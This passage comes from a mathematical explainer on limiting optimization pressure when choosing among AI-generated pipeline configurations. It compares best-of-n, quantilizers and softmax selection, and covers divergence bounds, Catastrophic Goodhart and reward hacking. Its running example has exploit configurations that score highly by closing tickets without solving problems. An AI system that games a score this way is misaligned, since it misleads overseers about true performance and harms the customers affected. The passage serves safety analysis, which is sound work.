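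To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats this way, no configuration may have a probability above about 1 in 1,800 with 10 draws, or about 1 in 198,000 with 100 draws. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With ten equally likely configurations and 10 draws, repeats are common, yet the true divergence is 1.36 nats and the formula gives 1.40.

For other cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses one extra piece of information, the base probability ε of the configuration that won. It treats the winner as if it were the best configuration of all, and everything below it as continuous:

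d(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · ln[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε].

When nε is tiny, this reduces to the usual formula. When nε is large, it approaches ln(1/ε), the divergence of a rule that always picks that configuration. If ε belongs to the true top scorer, d(ε) is provably an upper bound. If ε belongs to the observed winner, Beirami and colleagues only conjecture that d(ε) is an upper bound on average, though they found no exception in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. They also tried d(ε) on a few hand-picked questions to a 9-billion-parameter language model. For questions with little variety in the answers, such as the capital of France, the usual formula was already loose at around 20 draws.

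### When the proposer repeats itself

A language model asked a hundred times for a better customer-support pipeline may return the same few ideas repeatedly. Suppose one configuration makes up 20% of the base distribution and ranks first. As n grows, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution then levels off at ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives 3.62 nats for 100 draws, so judging the strength of selection by n alone greatly overstates how far the search has moved the choice.

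A coarse score has a similar effect. A pass/fail test on 200 tickets can produce only 201 different scores, so ties are common. In the ticket example, where each of the three kinds of configuration has a single score and ties are broken at random, the true divergence of best-of-10 from the base distribution is 0.94 nats.

The divergence can level off before selection has finished, though. Another of Beirami and colleagues' examples has five outcomes, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. With 100 draws the divergence is about 1.4 nats, because the selected outcome is almost always the best of the four common ones. With 10,000 draws it is about 5.7 nats, because the draws probably include the rare one. An exploit that the proposer seldom writes could likewise turn up after a long stretch in which extra draws seemed to change nothing.

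Discarding duplicates also changes the calculation. Suppose a developer tells the search to keep drawing until it has ten different configurations, to avoid scoring the same one twice. If the proposer writes one plain prompt 99% of the time and its remaining 1% never repeats, this takes about 900 draws on average. The chance of picking x is at most the expected number of times x appears, which is p(x) times the average number of draws, including discarded ones. That average therefore caps the density ratio, so the cap is about 900 instead of 10. Drawing exactly ten, reusing the score of any repeat, and accepting fewer distinct candidates also avoids repeat scoring, but keeps the cap at 10.

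### Other measures of the distance

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same KL bound by a different method, which extends to many other measures of divergence. Every score can be written as an increasing function of a random number from an exponential distribution. The best of n scores is then that function applied to the largest of n such numbers. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to two distributions never increases the divergence between them. The divergence between best-of-n and the base distribution is therefore at most the divergence between the largest of n exponential numbers and a single one, which has a closed form.

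Unlike Beirami and colleagues' proof, the argument also covers infinite sets of options and tied scores, provided ties are settled without favouring any of the tied options. Equality holds if there are infinitely many options, no two share a score and the distribution of scores is continuous with no gaps.

In the table below, r stands for the density ratio.

| Measure | What it averages or compares | Bound for best-of-n | n = 10 | n = 100 |
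|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln r, over what the rule selects | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 1.40 | 3.62 |
| Forward KL | −ln r, over the base distribution | n − 1 − ln n | 6.70 | 94.4 |
| Chi-squared | (r − 1)², over the base distribution | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 4.26 | 49.3 |
| Total variation | Largest change in the probability of any event | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Hellinger | (1 − √r)², over the base distribution | 2(1 − √n)²/(n + 1) | 0.85 | 1.60 |
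| Rényi, order α | ln of the average of r^α over the base distribution, divided by α − 1 | ln[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1) | 1.66 (α = 2) | 3.92 (α = 2) |

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret. With 10 draws, selection can raise the probability of a property by up to 70 percentage points. This maximum occurs when the configurations with the property are exactly the top 23% of the ranking, from which best-of-10 picks 92% of the time.

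Selection can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base distribution times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For best-of-10, that is about 2.1 standard deviations. This bound holds even when hidden effects can be good as well as bad, where the simple multiple of the base average fails, but it is sometimes looser. In the ticket example, brushed-off customers average 100 a month with a standard deviation of almost 1,000, so the chi-squared bound allows an average of about 2,150, while the density ratio cap allows only 1,000.

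As α grows, the Rényi bound approaches ln n, the logarithm of the largest possible density ratio. The Rényi divergences thus connect the KL divergence, which describes the typical choice, with the cap, which describes the worst one. The difference matters because best-of-n can have a small KL divergence from the base distribution and still make a rare, costly configuration much more likely.

Mroueh also shows that if scores under the base distribution are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no selection rule with a given KL divergence from that distribution can raise the expected score by more than σ√(2·KL). For best-of-10, the limit is 1.67σ and the actual gain is 1.54σ, and for best-of-100, the limit is 2.69σ and the gain is 2.51σ. In both cases, best-of-n achieves most of the score gain that its divergence permits, though a higher score may not mean a higher true value.

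### What any rule can pick from n draws

For safety, the most useful bound is also the simplest. Suppose a fraction ε of the base distribution is harmful, and a rule picks one configuration from n independent draws. It can pick a harmful one only if the pool contains one. All n draws are harmless with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

P(harmful pick) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This argument doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds for best-of-n, for softmax selection within the pool, and even for a saboteur who recognizes every harmful configuration and always chooses one if the pool contains one. Best-of-n reaches the bound when the harmful configurations score higher than all the others, as the ticket example assumes.

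| n | Ordinary | Careful | Exploit | Expected score (tickets closed) | Expected true value (problems solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 68.2 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 83.1% | 3.9% | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 89.8% | 9.6% | 81.8 | 72.2 |
| 16 | 0.0% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 83.0 | 68.1 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 92.7 | 29.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The number of problems solved peaks at 74.5 with five draws. With 18 or more draws, the company would do better to deploy a random, unscored configuration from the proposer, even though the expected score is still rising.

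While nε is small, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to nε, so the chance of harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of draws. The growth then slows as the chance approaches 1. This slowing is why best-of-100 picks an exploit 63% of the time in the example, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer, with the same density ratio cap of 100, picks one every time.

The chance that best-of-n picks an exploit depends heavily on where exploits rank. If they occupy the range from percentile a to percentile b (as fractions), that chance is bⁿ − aⁿ. Suppose the 1% of exploits sit just above the 90th percentile instead of at the top. Best-of-10 then picks one 4.1% of the time, but best-of-100 picks one only about once in 19,000 searches, because something better almost always turns up. More draws make mediocre exploits less likely to be picked, while excellent ones become nearly certain to win. An owner who doesn't know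 how highly the proposer's exploits rank can rely only on the worst case.

The pool size sets an upper bound on the risk, and a softer selection rule can lower the risk further. With a pool of 50, the pool bound is 39%, compared with about 10% for the earlier rule of picking at random from the top 5.

The pool size also limits how strongly any rule can select, because the chance of picking x is at most the chance that x is in the pool, which is at most n·p(x). The KL divergence is therefore at most ln n for every such rule. *ExpBoN* (2026), which describes a variant of best-of-n with exponential noise, includes ln n in its bound on this divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites a related theorem by Block and Polyanskiy on how many draws a rule needs to imitate a chosen target distribution. For example, a 0.01-quantilizer multiplies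 the probability of configurations in the top 1% by 100, and a rule with 10 draws can give them at most a tenth of that probability.

To use the pool bound, owners need independent draws and an estimate of ε. If a language model reads its earlier proposals before writing the next one, the draws are not independent.

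## How does softmax selection work, and where do pipeline searches already use it?

Best-of-n always keeps the winner of its pool, while softmax selection gives every candidate a chance that grows with its score. In symbols, with Z scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1,

P_λ(x) = p(x)·e^(λs(x)) / Z, where Z = E_p[e^(λs)].

If two configurations are equally likely under the base distribution and one scores 0.1 higher, then with λ = 10 the higher-scoring one is e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, times as likely to be picked. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the selection probabilities. Multiplying every score by 100 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100, so a value of λ means little unless we know the scale of the scores.

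### The most score for a given KL divergence

No rule with the same KL divergence from the base distribution gets a higher expected score than softmax selection. To see why, take any rule R and write KL(A‖B) for the average of ln(A/B) over what A selects. By definition, ln(P_λ/p) = λs − ln Z, so

KL(R‖P_λ) = KL(R‖p) − λE_R[s] + ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Therefore

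λE_R[s] ≤ KL(R‖p) + ln Z,

with equality only when R is P_λ itself. A rule that stays at least as close to the base distribution as softmax selection does can't have a higher expected score.

Softmax selection's advantage over best-of-n is tiny for percentiles but can be large for raw scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outcomes, with base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At the same KL divergence of 1.23 nats, best-of-10 has an expected score of 0.42 and softmax selection with λ = 4.5 has an expected score of 0.53. Much of best-of-10's divergence comes from raising the middle outcome's probability from 20% to 54%, which adds little to the expected score.

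### Three rules with the same cap

If scores are percentiles, softmax selection with λ = 10 has almost exactly the same density ratio cap as best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer. Its density at percentile u is λe^(λu)/(e^λ − 1), which reaches 10.0 at u = 1. The last two columns show the rules' results for the ticket example, with ties broken at random.

| Rule | Mean percentile | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of an exploit | Problems solved per 100 tickets |
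|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95.0 | 2.30 | 10.0% | 72.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 90.9 | 1.40 | 9.6% | 72.2 |
| Softmax on percentiles, λ = 10 | 90.0 | 1.30 | 9.5% | 72.0 |

At this cap the quantilizer gets the highest mean percentile, which follows from Taylor's theorem. At a fixed KL divergence of 1.40 nats, softmax selection has the highest mean percentile, at 90.95. Best-of-10 is slightly lower at 90.91, and the quantilizer is lower still. The largest density ratio for softmax selection is about 11.

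Each rule is the best one under a different measure of departure from the base distribution: the largest density ratio for the quantilizer, KL divergence for softmax selection, and Rényi divergence of order n/(n − 1) for best-of-n. A rule can get the highest mean percentile for a given limit on the average of r^α, where r is the density ratio, by making r^(α − 1) proportional to the percentile u. The best-of-n ratio, n·u^(n−1), meets this condition when α = n/(n − 1). For n = 10 the order is 1.11, close to the order of 1 that corresponds to KL divergence, which is why best-of-10 and softmax selection differ so little.

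The exploit probabilities in the table are nearly equal because the exploits rank at the very top, where all three rules have a density ratio near 10. So the choice of rule matters little for a rare exploit that outscores everything else. It matters more for harms spread across the top tenth of the ranking, which the quantilizer makes 10 times as likely and best-of-10 makes about 6.5 times as likely.

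### Ranks or raw scores

Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, but softmax selection normally uses their values, so an exploit's chance of being selected also depends on how far it outscores the other candidates.

Suppose the company applies softmax selection to the raw share of tickets closed, which is 0.6 for ordinary configurations, 0.8 for careful ones and 1.0 for exploits. With λ = 8.56, exploits again have a density ratio of 10 and a 10% chance of selection. But ordinary configurations still have a 20% chance, and the expected number of problems solved per 100 tickets is 68.1, barely more than the 67.2 from a random draw. The best choice of λ, about 5.3, raises this to 69.7. The expected number is 74.5 with best-of-5 and 78 with a quantilizer at q = 0.4.

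If a bug then double-counts each ticket closed by an exploit, exploits score 2.0. At λ = 8.56, softmax selection picks an exploit 99.8% of the time. The bug doesn't change how often the quantilizer and best-of-n pick exploits, because exploits already ranked first.

Limiting scores to a fixed range reduces this danger. If the highest possible score exceeds the lowest by Δ, no density ratio under softmax selection can exceed e^(λΔ). For scores between 0 and 1, setting λ = 2.3 therefore keeps the ratio below 10, whatever the proposer writes. This selects much less strongly than the λ = 8.56 above, which gave a ratio of 10 only because of how the scores happened to be distributed. Converting scores to percentiles within the pool also stops one enormous score from dominating.

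### Soft best-of-n

Nobody can compute Z for a proposer that writes free text, because it is an average over every configuration the proposer could produce. Soft best-of-n avoids the problem by applying softmax selection within a pool:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the base distribution.
2. Score each one.
3. Pick candidate i with probability e^(λs_i) / Σ_j e^(λs_j).

The base probabilities do not appear in step 3 because the draws already reflect them. At λ = 0 the rule picks a candidate uniformly from the pool, which amounts to one draw from the base distribution, and at very large λ it becomes best-of-n. (*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* writes the formula with a temperature, which is 1/λ here.)

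As the pool grows, the result approaches ideal softmax selection. Suppose one of the n draws is x. The rule picks that draw with probability e^(λs(x)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the pool. Any of the n draws could have been x, so

P_n(x) = n·p(x)·e^(λs(x)) · E[1/(e^(λs(x)) + the sum over the other n − 1 draws)].

The function 1/t is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing the random sum with its average can only lower the result. The average is (n − 1)Z, which gives a lower bound on P_n(x) that is close to P_λ(x) when n is large. Comparing the two distributions yields

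KL(P_λ‖P_n) ≤ ln(1 + v/n),

where v is the variance of e^(λs) under the base distribution divided by Z². The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, v is at most sinh²(λ/2), but the actual value can be far smaller. At λ = 10, the worst case is about 5,500, while percentile scores give v = 4. A pool of 50 then has a divergence of at most 0.08 nats from the ideal distribution, whereas the worst-case formula would require about 55,000 draws to guarantee 0.1.

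If scores are known only to lie between 0 and 1, choosing λ ≤ ln(1 + 4nε) keeps the divergence below ε. With 50 draws and ε = 0.1, this allows λ up to about 3. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also shows that if the ideal rule would raise no configuration's probability by more than a factor of M + 1, the expected score falls short of the ideal by at most a fraction M/(M + n). With a factor of 10 (M = 9) and 50 draws, the shortfall is at most about 15%.

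The same work claims that the rate of 1/n cannot be improved in general, but this appears to be a mistake. Its supporting example, which has two outcomes, gives the divergence as exactly v/n, which is impossible because v/n is larger than the upper bound of ln(1 + v/n). If the outcomes are equally likely, score 0 and 1, and λ = 1, direct calculation gives 0.111 nats for one draw and about 0.0009 for ten. This roughly hundredfold drop for ten times the draws suggests a rate of 1/n². That rate is expected with a finite set of options, because the error in each probability is of order 1/n and the KL divergence between two close distributions grows with the square of the error. The upper bound still holds, but the method converges faster than the work claims.

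Soft best-of-n also has a convenient cap on the density ratio. A candidate's weight is at most e^(λΔ) times that of any other candidate, so its chance of being picked from a pool of n is at most e^(λΔ)/(e^(λΔ) + n − 1). Summing over the n draws gives a cap of

n·e^(λΔ) / (e^(λΔ) + n − 1).

This never exceeds either n, the cap for best-of-n, or e^(λΔ), the cap for ideal softmax selection. With 50 draws and e^(λΔ) = 10, it is 8.5.

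A pool too small to match the ideal softmax distribution may be safer, because it often contains no exploit. In the ticket example with λ = 8.56, ideal softmax selection picks an exploit 10% of the time, compared with about 9.3% for soft best-of-100 and 5.4% for soft best-of-10. Experiments would have to test whether using a small pool improves results when the score is wrong, since the convergence theorem can't establish that.

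### AFlow and HierFlow: softmax for choosing a parent

Pipeline searches already use softmax formulas, but for a different decision. They use them to choose a *parent*, the earlier configuration that the proposer will modify next. AFlow picks parent i with probability

P(i) = w/n + (1 − w) · e^(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j e^(α(s_j − s_max)),

where n is the number of eligible configurations, w is the weight on a uniform draw and α does the job of λ. Subtracting the highest score, s_max, does not affect the probabilities. The eligible configurations are the top few found so far and the blank workflow that started the search. Zhang and colleagues include the blank workflow so that the search can always start afresh instead of getting stuck on variations of one idea.

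The description of the method gives α = 0.4 and w = 0.2, but the detailed pseudocode swaps the two values. The pseudocode also draws only from the top three workflows, without the blank one.

The formula doesn't specify the scale of the scores, and the scale matters far more than the swapped values. At α = 0.4, a ten-point lead multiplies the softmax odds by e^4, or about 55, if scores run from 0 to 100. If scores run from 0 to 1, the same lead is 0.1 and multiplies the odds by only 1.04. The table shows an example with α = 0.4 and w = 0.2.

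| Eligible configuration | Accuracy | Chance as parent, scores 0–100 | Chance as parent, scores 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 80% | 55.5% | 25.5% |
| Second | 78% | 27.7% | 25.4% |
| Third | 75% | 11.8% | 25.1% |
| Blank workflow | 60% | 5.0% | 24.0% |

On the 0–1 scale, the softmax term has almost no effect, and only the restriction to the top few favours high scorers. On the 0–100 scale, the uniform term is useful because it guarantees each of the four candidates at least a 5% chance, so the best can never be more than 17 times as likely as the worst.

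*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the formula with α = 0.4 and a uniform weight of 0.3. It splits each query into subtasks and searches for a small pipeline for each one, choosing parents from all the pipelines tried so far for that subtask. A language model rates each pipeline from 0 to 10 on correctness, fit with the expected inputs and outputs, reliability and usefulness, and the score is the sum of the four ratings. One extra point therefore multiplies the softmax odds by 1.5, and ten extra points, a quarter of the full range, multiply them by 55.

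### GEPA: parents that lead on some cases

GEPA doesn't use a softmax formula, but its choice of parent is also random. *GEPA* (2025) avoids always building on the best prompt found so far because, once the search finds a dominant strategy, further changes rarely beat it, and the search can use up its budget without learning anything new.

GEPA instead records scores on each test case. A candidate is eligible to be a parent if it has or ties for the best score on at least one case. The search then drops candidates whose cases other candidates already cover. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), GEPA finally samples each remaining candidate in proportion to the number of cases on which it is tied for best. If three candidates lead on six, three and one of ten cases, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. A candidate that alone solves a case can therefore still be selected, even with a poor average.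 The probabilities don't depend on the scale of the scores.

This helps when candidates have different strengths, but not against an exploit that gets the top score on every task. In the ticket example, an exploit closes every test ticket, so it ties for best on all of them. Once it enters the pool, it makes every other candidate redundant, and only exploits can be parents.

A new GEPA prompt also has to pass a test before it enters the pool. The search runs the new prompt and its parent on the same small batch of training cases, and the new prompt goes on to full validation only if it scores strictly higher. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that this filter uses different cases from the later validation, so a prompt has to do well on both sets. That removes some prompts that scored well by luck but, as with held-out tickets, it doesn't remove exploits.

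### BayesFlow: softmax as the stated target

*BayesFlow* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to softmax selection in the full sense. It treats pipeline generation as sampling, not optimization. Its target distribution is the proposer's own distribution multiplied by exp(accuracy), which is softmax selection with λ = 1. Accuracy is measured on the validation set and runs from 0 to 1.

This target is also very soft, because no pipeline can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely under it as under the proposer. In the ticket example, it would raise the share of exploits from 1% to only 1.4%, but the expected score only from 68.2 to 69.3.

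The method builds pipelines one step at a time:

1. The proposer extends each of N partial pipelines by one step.
2. It completes each partial pipeline in K different ways, and the search measures the accuracy of each completion.
3. A partial pipeline's weight is the average of exp(accuracy) over its completions.
4. The search draws N partial pipelines in proportion to their weights, so good ones tend to appear several times and poor ones tend to disappear.

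A simpler method is to draw complete pipelines and resample them with weights exp(accuracy), which is soft best-of-n with λ = 1. Yuan and colleagues prefer the step-by-step method because a few large weights can dominate the resampling. This can happen at large λ, but at λ = 1 no weight can be more than 2.7 times another. With ten draws, the worst-case bound for soft best-of-n guarantees a distribution within 0.03 nats of the target.

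The paper states a theorem that the step-by-step method converges to the target as N grows. The algorithm as printed seems to select more strongly than the target, because it applies the full weight again at every step. Suppose the first step is a choice between A and B, each with probability 1/2, and A always leads to an accuracy of 1 and B to an accuracy of 0. The target gives A a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. Resampling after the first step produces this probability, but resampling again after the second step raises it to 88%. Dividing each weight by the one from the previous step, as is common in this family of sampling methods, would keep it at 73%.

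BayesFlow's full version also has a refiner, adapted largely from AFlow's search, which adds improved complete pipelines to the pool. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to the target no longer holds with the refiner on, and they offer a weaker result instead. If the refiner changes the distribution by at most ε in total variation at each of T steps, the final distribution is within (T − 1)ε of the target. For five steps and ε = 0.05, the probability that a pipeline has a given property, such as being an exploit, could differ from its target value by up to 20 percentage points.

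### All of these searches return the top scorer

| System | How it chooses what to build on | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Uniform draw mixed with softmax, over the top few and the blank workflow | Highest average validation score |
| HierFlow | Uniform draw mixed with softmax, over all pipelines tried for a subtask | Highest-scoring pipeline for each subtask |
| GEPA | In proportion to the number of cases led | Highest average validation score |
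| BayesFlow | Resampling partial pipelines by average exp(accuracy) | Highest validation accuracy among all complete pipelines generated |

GEPA's descendants and competitors also make their final selection by highest score. *Adaptive-GEPA* (2026), which routes different requests to different specialist prompts, returns the program with the highest mean validation score. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes SkillOpt, a method that edits a file of written instructions for a model. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if the score on a held-out selection set strictly exceeds the best so far.

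Choosing parents at random helps a search escape local optima and find higher scores, so it strengthens optimization overall. A quantilizer randomizes what to deploy for nearly the opposite purpose, to limit optimization. If a search tests 20 configurations and the highest-scoring one is an exploit, the search returns the exploit, however softly it chose the parents. The caps on the density ratio for softmax selection and soft best-of-n don't apply to that final choice.

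The final scores are also imperfect, so choosing the highest-scoring pipeline can favor one whose score is too high. AFlow builds its validation set from the problems on which the blank workflow's score varied most between runs. Chance therefore probably affects these scores more than it would on a random set of problems, although averaging five runs helps. HierFlow relies on a language model's marks. Li and colleagues found that, on a set of mathematics problems, the marking model's decision to accept or reject a pipeline matched the correctness of the final answer 85.8% of the time.

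AFlow and BayesFlow would need little change to randomize their final choice. AFlow already keeps a score for every workflow it tests, and BayesFlow returns its whole collection alongside the winner. Either could draw at random from its top four workflows instead of taking the first. If the top-ranked workflow were an exploit and the other three were not, the chance of deploying the exploit would fall from 100% to 25%, but the expected score would be the average of the top four instead of the highest. The exact 1/q guarantee would not automatically hold, because the scores from earlier rounds have already influenced what the proposer writes.

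## What can go wrong even when the divergence is small?

Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of at most 1.40 nats from the base distribution, but that bound alone only weakly limits rare harm. A selection rule known only to satisfy it could select an exploit with a base probability of 1% as often as 45% of the time. If the rule picks from ten independent draws, the pool bound lowers that maximum to 9.6%.

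The 45% comes from the cheapest way to favour an event. If a rule raises the event's probability from ε to b and scales everything else down evenly, its KL divergence is

b ln(b/ε) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − ε)),

and no other rule with the same b has a lower one. For ε = 0.01, this reaches 1.40 nats at b = 0.45. All the limits in the table hold for best-of-10, but they differ enormously for rarer events.

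| Base probability of the event | Limit from KL ≤ 1.40 | Limit from chi-squared ≤ 4.26 | Limit from ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 21.5% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 2.1% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13% | 0.21% | 0.001% |

Because KL divergence is an average, raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% adds only 0.08 nats, even though the event becomes 10,000 times as likely. Capping the density ratio at R prevents any event from becoming more than R times as likely. It also keeps the KL divergence at or below ln R, but limiting the KL divergence does not cap the ratio.

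A rule that looks cautious because its KL divergence is small can still pick an exploit often. Suppose a company draws 1,000 candidates and deploys the top scorer one time in seven and a random draw otherwise. The KL divergence is at most a seventh of the figure for best-of-1,000, or 0.84 nats, which is below the upper bound for best-of-10. But if an exploit has a base probability of 0.1% and outranks everything else, this rule picks it 9.1% of the time, compared with 1.0% for best-of-10. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture to show that the expected score can grow without limit while a KL-based measure of selection stays bounded.

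### Catastrophic Goodhart

The problem is worst when scores can be extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language model training that raises a learned score while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. The paper treats the score as true value plus error. It proves that with some kinds of error, a policy can have an enormous expected score and almost no KL divergence, yet no gain in true value.

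The result depends on *heavy tails*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, Kwa and colleagues construct another distribution whose mean is as high as desired and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as desired:

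1. Choose a cut-off t and a constant c smaller than t.
2. Raise the total probability of all scores above t to c/t, keeping their proportions.
3. Scale down the probability of the other scores to compensate.

Scores above t now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

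Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so the mean score is 1.5. Setting c = 10 gives the following results.

| Cut-off t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Density ratio above t | KL divergence (nats) | Expected score | Largest possible rise in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 | 16.3 | 1.45 σ |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 10 million | 0.15 | 16.5 | 0.55 σ |
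| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1 billion | 0.02 | 16.5 | 0.20 σ |

The last column uses Mroueh's limit of σ√(2·KL) on the gain in true value, assuming that true value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The expected score stays about eleven times its original value, while the possible gain in true value shrinks towards zero. This part of the argument holds only if true value is light-tailed, but error and true value don't have to be independent.

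The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence, which could also raise true value. They state that when error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected true value without limit. This needs a slightly stronger condition than they give, because if the error is exponentially distributed, the objective has no maximum below a certain penalty, and so there is no optimal policy.

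Even when tails are light, it matters whether the error is independent of true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all very high scorers then have true values in that range and large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that expected true value among them tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because candidates near the top of the range need smaller errors to pass. With either limit, expected true value stops improving, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value.

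Taking everything above a score threshold is quantilization, so another of their theorems applies directly to a quantilizer with a very small q. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the base average as q approaches zero, making selection no better or worse on average than a random draw.

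Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot replies to see whether real scores have heavy tails. The scores of ordinary generated text looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the text they found was so improbable that using it just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A KL limit would work well against this kind of exploit.

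### What a capped density ratio still secures

A ticket-closing rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But hidden cost may still be heavy-tailed, for instance if a few configurations leak customer records, and the same three-step construction then applies to it. A small KL divergence therefore can't limit expected hidden cost when the possible costs are very large, even if the score is bounded.

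The quantilizer and best-of-n bounds still hold because they require only a finite average cost under the base distribution. Suppose the chance of a hidden cost above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. The bounds then limit the expected cost to 15, ten times the mean, for both best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer. Even if the score ranked configurations by hidden cost, with the most harmful first, the expected cost would be only 2.9 for best-of-10 and 3.2 for the quantilizer.

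If the average loss is infinite, as it is, for example, when the chance of a loss above x is 1/x, multiplying it by 10 gives no useful bound. The cap still limits the probability of a loss above any given size. A loss above 1,000 has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, and neither rule can raise that probability above 1 in 100.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a related result for best-of-n. They assume that the chance of a score exceeding x falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale and θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The expected score of best-of-n then grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), so they conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. Their assumption excludes power laws such as 1/x³, for which the expected top score grows roughly as the cube root of n. Their theorem also limits only the expected score, and a modest score can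 still come from an exploit.

### Chi-squared divergence as a middle course

Chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the density ratio, so it penalizes large ratios much more than KL divergence does. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a variant of the earlier standard-deviation bound, for any quantity f and selection rule R:

|E_R[f]| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(E_p[f²]).

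If f is a hidden cost, this bound requires the squared cost to have a finite average under the base distribution. The density ratio cap requires only that the cost itself have a finite average. The usual KL inequality requires e^f to have a finite average, so it doesn't apply to heavy-tailed costs.

Taking f as the size of the score's error gives a limit on the average error of the selected configuration. In the ticket example, 1% of configurations have an error of 100 tickets per 100 and the rest have none, so the root-mean-square error is 10. The limit for best-of-10 is therefore 23 tickets per 100, and its actual average error is 9.6. For best-of-100, the limit is 71 and the actual average error is 63.

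Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a good candidate. The other grows in proportion to √n times the root-mean-square error. They also construct cases in which this growth occurs, so a tighter proof can't remove it in general.

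Their alternative keeps the number of draws separate from the strength of selection. It aims for the density ratio

r(x) = max(0, (s(x) − t)/β),

where β sets the softness and t is whatever threshold makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is the best trade-off between expected score and chi-squared divergence. More draws bring the result closer to this target without making the target any sharper.

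In the ticket example, with scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.08, the ideal version of this rule picks a careful configuration 95% of the time and an exploit 5%. The configurations it picks solve about 76 problems per 100 tickets, compared with 69.7 for the best softmax selection on the same scores. If a bug doubles the exploits' score, the rule picks an exploit 17% of the time, compared with 91% for softmax selection at the λ that worked best before the bug.

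The rules in the earlier sections fit the same pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that under a limit on Rényi divergence of order α, the best rule gives each configuration above a threshold t a density ratio proportional to (s − t)^(1/(α − 1)). At α = 2 this is the linear rule of Huang and colleagues. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so everything above the threshold gets the same ratio and the rule becomes a quantilizer. As α falls towards 1, the rule approaches softmax selection.

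### When the score is correlated with true value

Owners usually choose a score because it tracks what they want in ordinary cases. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines *reward hacking* only for scores that have a positive correlation r with true value under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a score has lower true value than the base policy. This definition excludes results that are disappointing but no worse than the base policy's, as well as optimization of a score that was unrelated to the goal from the start.

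Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true value. Write Δs and Δv for the changes in expected score and true value, and σ_s and σ_v for their standard deviations under the base distribution. Then

Δv/σ_v ≥ (1/r) × [Δs/σ_s − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

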